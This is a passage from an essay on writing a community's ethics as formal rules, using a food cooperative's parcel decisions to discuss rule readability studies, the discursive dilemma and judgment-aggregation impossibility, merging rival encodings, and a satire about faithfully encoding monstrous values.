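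Wang and colleagues propose a method that would suit the cooperative well. When a text doesn't settle a question, a solver would find the smallest set of extra premises that would settle it, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the last parcel, the solver might report that Asha gets it if hunger overrides promises, and that Ben gets it if promises override hunger. The members, not the model, would then decide whether to adopt one of these premises or leave the question open.

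A translation's mistakes do less harm when members use it only to raise questions. A mistranslated rule may cause a false alarm and waste part of a meeting, but it can't send the parcel to the wrong person. A missed conflict is harder to notice, particularly if the model silently corrected it. Members can test for this by leaving in a known conflict, such as the one between Asha and Ben, and seeing whether the checker reports it.

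## Who writes for a community, and what happens when people disagree?

Somebody has to write down a community's ethics, whether in English or in code. In the food cooperative, this will probably be the one volunteer who can program. If the other members can't read the result, the volunteer's decisions about what counts as work, or when a promise lapses, become the cooperative's official view without anyone having agreed to them. This can happen even when the volunteer acts in good faith, if they fill a gap in the rules and forget to mention it.

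### Who can read the rules?

Researchers who use formal logic to control machines often say that people can read the rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on people.

They therefore ran a test with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods well. Each person saw 30 small games of capture the flag, with rules that limited how one team could move, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. People got 45% right, while guessing among the three possible answers would score about a third. Putting the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

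People were mostly right when the rules guaranteed a win and mostly wrong when the rules allowed a loss, so they tended to approve whatever they were reading. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were also overconfident. This tendency to approve would favour the cooperative's volunteer, because members who can't quite follow a rule may assume that it does what it should. Five of the law students who read Catala code made a similar mistake when they certified a program with a planted bug.

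In *STL*, a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help readers by making some of them work through examples. These readers had to draw three winning plans that obeyed a set of rules before accepting it, or a losing plan before rejecting it. Overall accuracy was 65%, but there were now only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. People who drew plans did not do significantly better than people who just read the rules.

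These experiments used rules for games rather than ethics, and the rules were simple. Siu told MIT News that they were no longer than a paragraph and much shorter than those in any real system. The task was also harder than deciding who should get one parcel, because people had to think of everything the rules allowed. The cooperative's members can leave that search to a solver and judge the cases it finds. If nobody runs the search, they face the same task as the people in these experiments.

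### Languages for people who don't program

One response is to design a language that looks more like English. *Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* (2025) presents such a language for handling conflicts between ethical and legal norms. Someone writing in it names each norm, labels it as ethical or legal, gives it a priority and says which norm overrides which. Software then translates this into rules for an existing reasoning program.

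In the main example, a medical AI needs a patient's consent before it opens their data, but the law allows access without consent in an emergency. This line settles the conflict:

```
ConsentRequirement overrides DataDisclosure if "emergencySituation(patient)";
```

In ordinary English, it means that the need for consent takes priority in an emergency, so the AI could not open an unconscious patient's records. The paper explains it the other way round, as if "if" meant "unless", and the logical rules printed later follow that explanation. Those rules cover only three of the four combinations of consent and emergency, leaving out the patient who consents during an emergency.

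A nurse or a lawyer could probably spot the misleading "if", and it would be much harder to spot in a formula. This is a good argument for readable languages. But the researchers wrote the example themselves, and they acknowledge they have not tested the language with people who work in law or ethics.

Another 2025 language covers how a group makes decisions, not what it believes is right. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Governance*, looked at 25 of the most popular open-source software projects and found that only two fully described how they were governed. In the proposed language, a project states who may vote on what, by which method and by when, and the voters can include AI agents. A program then collects the votes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and carries out the decision.

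The language makes it easy to settle questions of power in a line or two. In the sample policy, Joe's vote is worth 0.7, Paul may not vote, and a "majority" requires only 40% in favour. There may be good reasons for these rules, but a contributor who can't read the policy won't know to ask for them. Ait and colleagues suggest adding a chatbot or another interface for less technical people. Their paper describes a vision and a working prototype but reports no tests with users.

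An earlier language of this kind was tested with users. Wang, Vincent and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pika* that requiring communities to write their rules in code can reinforce "technocratic autocracies", where members who can't program can neither write nor check the rules. Pika replaces the code with a web form for groups that use the messaging service Slack. Users choose which action to govern, how to make the decision and extras such as notifications, and the software writes the program.

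Ten non-programmers who had helped run online communities tried it. Nine completed the first task. The second task was to set up an election that starts when someone posts a message naming the candidates, and seven of the nine who attempted it succeeded. Those who succeeded took about eight minutes per task. Programmers who wrote the same policies in code took about 20 minutes, even though they didn't have to debug their code. Four of the ten non-programmers spent half their time wording the messages that members would receive.

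Pika makes rules easier to write, but programmers still decide what its form offers. Pika reacts to events, so it could not express one participant's rule that a channel should elect new administrators if the current one has been inactive for a month. Many ethical norms also depend on lasting conditions, such as being hungry. Voting procedures have fairly clear parts, unlike "dignity", so the result is only weak evidence that people could fill in a form about their ethics.

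One participant suggested a panel of a coder, someone who understands governance and an ordinary member who has to live under the rules. The cooperative could try this with the people it already has, but it would still need a way to decide what to write when members disagree. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that even collective efforts to give AI a community's values can fall short of democratic legitimacy. It treats how to combine values as a separate issue from where they come from and how to measure them.

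### When the majority contradicts itself

Suppose that every member can read and write the language perfectly. There may still be no consistent encoding of what the majority believes. Three members, Ella, Farid and Gina, are discussing whether to serve Asha first:

| | Asha is in need | If Asha is in need, Asha should be served first | Asha should be served first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | Yes | Yes | Yes |
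| Farid | Yes | No | No |
| Gina | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Ella accepts both premises. Farid rejects the rule that need gives someone the right to go first. Gina supports the rule but doesn't accept the premise about Asha, because she has heard that Asha's sister brought food yesterday. Each premise therefore has the support of two members out of three, but two out of three reject the conclusion that follows from them. Each member's beliefs are consistent, so the group's contradiction isn't anybody's mistake, unlike a contradiction in one person's beliefs.

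In a court with three judges, two may find that there was a valid contract and two may find that the defendant did what it forbade, though only one judge believes both and would hold the defendant liable. Legal scholars had already noticed this problem when the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) wrote *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, where they call it the discursive dilemma.

An encoder can settle the dilemma without noticing it. If the members vote on each fact and rule, the program will serve Asha first, although two of the three think it shouldn't. If a researcher instead pools the members' choices about who should go first, the model won't serve Asha first. Both methods use the members' own judgements, and neither shows that the other gives the opposite answer.

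The contradiction can also build up slowly. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A cooperative that added one rule to its program at every monthly meeting could easily end up in the same position.

### The impossibility theorem

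A cleverer voting method won't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved that no method for combining judgements can satisfy three conditions and always give a rational result:

- **Universal domain.** The method works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

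A rational result here is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It is complete if, for each statement on the list, the group accepts either the statement or its negation. It is deductively closed if the group accepts every statement on the list that follows from the others it accepts. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge suitably connected statements. The published proof uses statements joined by "and", but according to a note, other connectives give a similar result.

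In the proof for Ella, Farid and Gina, two of them accept that Asha is in need, two accept the rule, and two accept that Asha should not be served first. Because these statements have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites: Asha is not in need, the rule is false, and Asha should be served first. But in classical logic, the rule is false only if Asha is in need and should not be served first, so the group contradicts itself again.

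A later theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, replaces anonymity and systematicity with weaker conditions. The group's judgement on each statement must depend only on the members' judgements of that statement, and the group must accept any statement that every member accepts. For a set of statements like the one about Asha, the only methods that meet these conditions and always give a complete and consistent result are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the same person's views.

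### Ways round the theorem

Every solution gives up one of the conditions. The members could vote only on the premises and let the program derive the rest, which gives up systematicity. The result is consistent, but nobody may want it. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises and so opposes the purchase, but each premise still passes by two votes to one, which commits them to buying the guard.

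Someone also has to decide which statements are the premises. Farid might be more certain that Asha shouldn't go first than he is of any general rule, and so start from that judgement. An encoder who writes down rules and derives verdicts from them has already decided against reasoning this way.

A community can also require more than a simple majority. If there are *k* statements and each one needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, the accepted statements can't contradict each other, provided each member's views are consistent. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each accepted statement, so at least one member must accept them all. But the threshold rises quickly with the number of statements. With three statements it is more than two thirds, so Ella, Farid and Gina would have to be unanimous, and they would decide nothing about Asha. With 50 statements it is more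 than 98%.

Discussion could also help, even if it doesn't produce agreement. Majority voting gives a consistent result if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The result matches the views of the person in the middle. Ella, Farid and Gina can't form such a line, because each is alone on one statement and would have to stand at one of the two ends. If Gina visited Asha and changed her mind about the need, she would share Ella's view, and the problem would disappear.

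The members could instead give one person the final say. This happens by default when a volunteer quietly fills a gap. List and Pettit suggest a more limited version, in which someone decides only when the paradox arises and members can appeal.

### Keeping three encodings

A program can also look for the consistent view that is closest to everyone's. It counts how many of the three statements each possible view would require a member to change, then adds up the changes:

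| Possible view of the group | Changes for Ella | Changes for Farid | Changes for Gina | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella's view | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Farid's view | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gina's view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Not in need, the rule holds, serve Asha first | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The three members' own views tie, so the program shows only that they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection by Duddy and Piggins that the method for measuring disagreement counts some disagreements twice. For example, Ella and Farid both think that Asha is in need, so if they disagree about the rule, they must also disagree about who goes first, and the method counts both disagreements.

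Duddy and Piggins measure the distance between two views as the smallest number of logically coherent steps from one to the other. Farid is one step from both Ella and Gina. Ella and Gina are two steps apart, because Ella could stop believing in the need and still coherently want Asha served first. Farid's view now wins with a total distance of 2, against 3 each for Ella's and Gina's, although none of the three has changed their mind. Splitting and merging norms caused a similar problem, because the verdict depended on how many properties the encoder had listed.

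It may be better not to choose. The cooperative could keep all three encodings and run each one on every case. Where they agree, the program gives one answer, and where they differ, it shows the members what they disagree about. A single encoding with recorded dissent would do much the same job:

```
Asha is in need                      accepted by 2 of 3 (not Gina)
in need -> served first              accepted by 2 of 3 (not Farid)
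Asha should be served first          follows, but 2 of 3 reject it
```

This leaves the encoding incomplete, but it is the most faithful option because the group has no single view to encode. Somebody still has to decide whom to serve. If the members vote only on that question, they settle one queue without committing the cooperative to a theory of need.

### When two communities share a delivery

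Suppose a church pantry across the road writes its own encoding. While each group hands out its own food, separate versions cause no trouble, as with Wolfram's forking constitutions. But if a supermarket starts sending one delivery to both, they need to agree on how to divide it.

Computer scientists have developed methods for merging knowledge bases that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes majority methods, which aim for the least total disagreement, from arbitration, which tries to spread disagreement evenly. Its example is three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. A majority method chooses both, so the third friend is overruled twice. Arbitration chooses only one of the two, so each friend is overruled once.

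When two communities are involved, someone also has to decide whether to count each community once or each member once. Under a majority method, a view with enough votes always wins, so counting every member means the larger community can outvote the smaller one.

Arbitration can produce a mixture that is worse than either of its parts, even though it sounds fairer. If two doctors recommend different treatments, for example, it may not be safe to combine them. Similarly, the cooperative and the pantry might end up with a rule to keep promises on weekdays and put hunger first at weekends, which neither group believes in.

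A merging program can also rank its sources and keep a lower-ranked statement only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. This works well where both groups already accept the ranking. For example, both would presumably put food safety law above their own rules. Ranking helps much less if the dispute is over whose ethics should come first.

All these methods depend on a word meaning the same thing in every source. Suppose `hungry` means "has not eaten for a day" at the cooperative and "comes from a household below the poverty line" at the pantry. If Asha is poor but had lunch, the cooperative records that she is not hungry and the pantry records that she is. The program will find a contradiction and may discard one of the records, although both are correct.

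False agreement is harder to notice. Both groups may have the rule "hungry people come first" but define "hungry" differently, so the program would merge the rules without warning even though the groups would serve different people. An encoder can prevent this by renaming the terms `coop_hungry` and `pantry_hungry`, but the program will then treat them as unrelated until somebody writes a rule that connects them. The two groups have to work out that rule together, since they may have chosen their definitions for good reasons.

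### An accurate encoding of a monstrous view

So far, the aim has been to represent communities accurately. In their satire *Slurry-as-a-Service* (March 2026), Hong, Eiger and colleagues ask what good that would do if the community's view were terrible. They write as a company whose product, ValueMulch, selects people, especially the elderly, and turns them into nutritious slurry. Critics have raised ethical objections, so the company now fits its selection model to the norms of 32 communities.

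Each community has a preferred rate for "mulching" the elderly, immigrants, dissidents and other groups. The model does very well by its own standards, coming within four percentage points of every rate in the three communities listed. Its output describes mulching as "a meaningful return to nature" where people honour the old. The company also lets customers choose "Dignity-First" or "Family-Friendly" mulching, which it calls "values as configuration". One resident is satisfied that people at least "get a say in how the AI decides to kill".

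The data are invented, so the paper doesn't show that any real system behaves this way. The authors argue that a system can match a community's values and still do something appalling. They say in a note that they don't consider all work on AI alignment evil, but they are concerned that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it allows technology to do harm.

ValueMulch would be wrong even if it encoded a community's views faithfully. If the company counted every complaint and a majority still wanted mulching, the killing would be just as wrong. A defender of encodings could object that ValueMulch isn't faithful, because the company replaces complaints with computer-generated survey answers and asks communities how to mulch people without seriously asking whether to. Both are real faults, and an honest project could make the second one too. The cooperative might ask its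 members a hundred questions about who should get the last parcel and never ask whether to buy more food.

A better reply is that representing a view doesn't endorse it. The researchers who encoded the Mīmāṃsā texts included a command to perform a sacrifice that kills an enemy, and nobody thinks they recommend it. An accurate encoding of a bad view can even help its critics. If most of the cooperative's members believe that newcomers should get only what is left over, but have never said so outright, writing it down lets a newcomer point to the line, and the others then have to defend it or change it.

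This reply fails when a machine acts on the encoding. If the same line controls the lock on the storeroom, the newcomer goes hungry, and whoever connected the program to the lock can't claim to have only reported what other people think. A program that only advises falls somewhere in between, but if the volunteers on duty always follow its suggestions, it has much the same effect as the lock.

Before letting a program act, people have to ask whether the action is acceptable, including to those who had no say in the encoding. Tests of faithfulness can't answer this, because they compare the program only with the members' beliefs. Outside limits, such as a law against discrimination, can rule out some actions whatever the members believe. Those limits also express somebody's ethics, so people have to defend them with reasons, and another survey of the members wouldn't be enough.

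### Does this assume moral relativism?

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some outlook, such as a community's. The satire's imaginary company embraces something like it when it hopes to move AI research past "outdated notions of universal ethics". A project that encodes each community's ethics separately, and judges each encoding by that community's beliefs, might also seem relativist.

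An encoding of a community's ethics can accurately describe what the members believe even if their belief is false. Someone who thinks there is one correct morality could still want an accurate encoding of a mistaken one, to study it or argue with it. They could also support separate encodings for different communities for practical reasons, for example because nobody can yet prove which morality is correct, or because people should have some freedom to run their own affairs.

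Relativism enters when someone goes from describing what a community believes to concluding that a machine ought to act on those beliefs there. People who build systems that act on encodings may make this inference without stating it. They could instead argue that acting on a community's beliefs is right, within certain limits, because people have a claim to govern themselves. But that is also a moral principle, and they would be applying it to every community, including any that rejects it.

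The disagreement among Ella, Farid and Gina is also a problem for relativists. If "Asha should be served first" is true or false only relative to the cooperative's outlook, it is unclear whether the claim is true, since each premise has majority support but the conclusion does not. Most people also belong to several communities, and a member of both the cooperative and the church would have two outlooks to consult about the same parcel.

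The members are probably not relativists. Someone who says nobody should go hungry usually means nobody anywhere. An encoding that applied the norm only to people who use the cooperative would misrepresent that belief.
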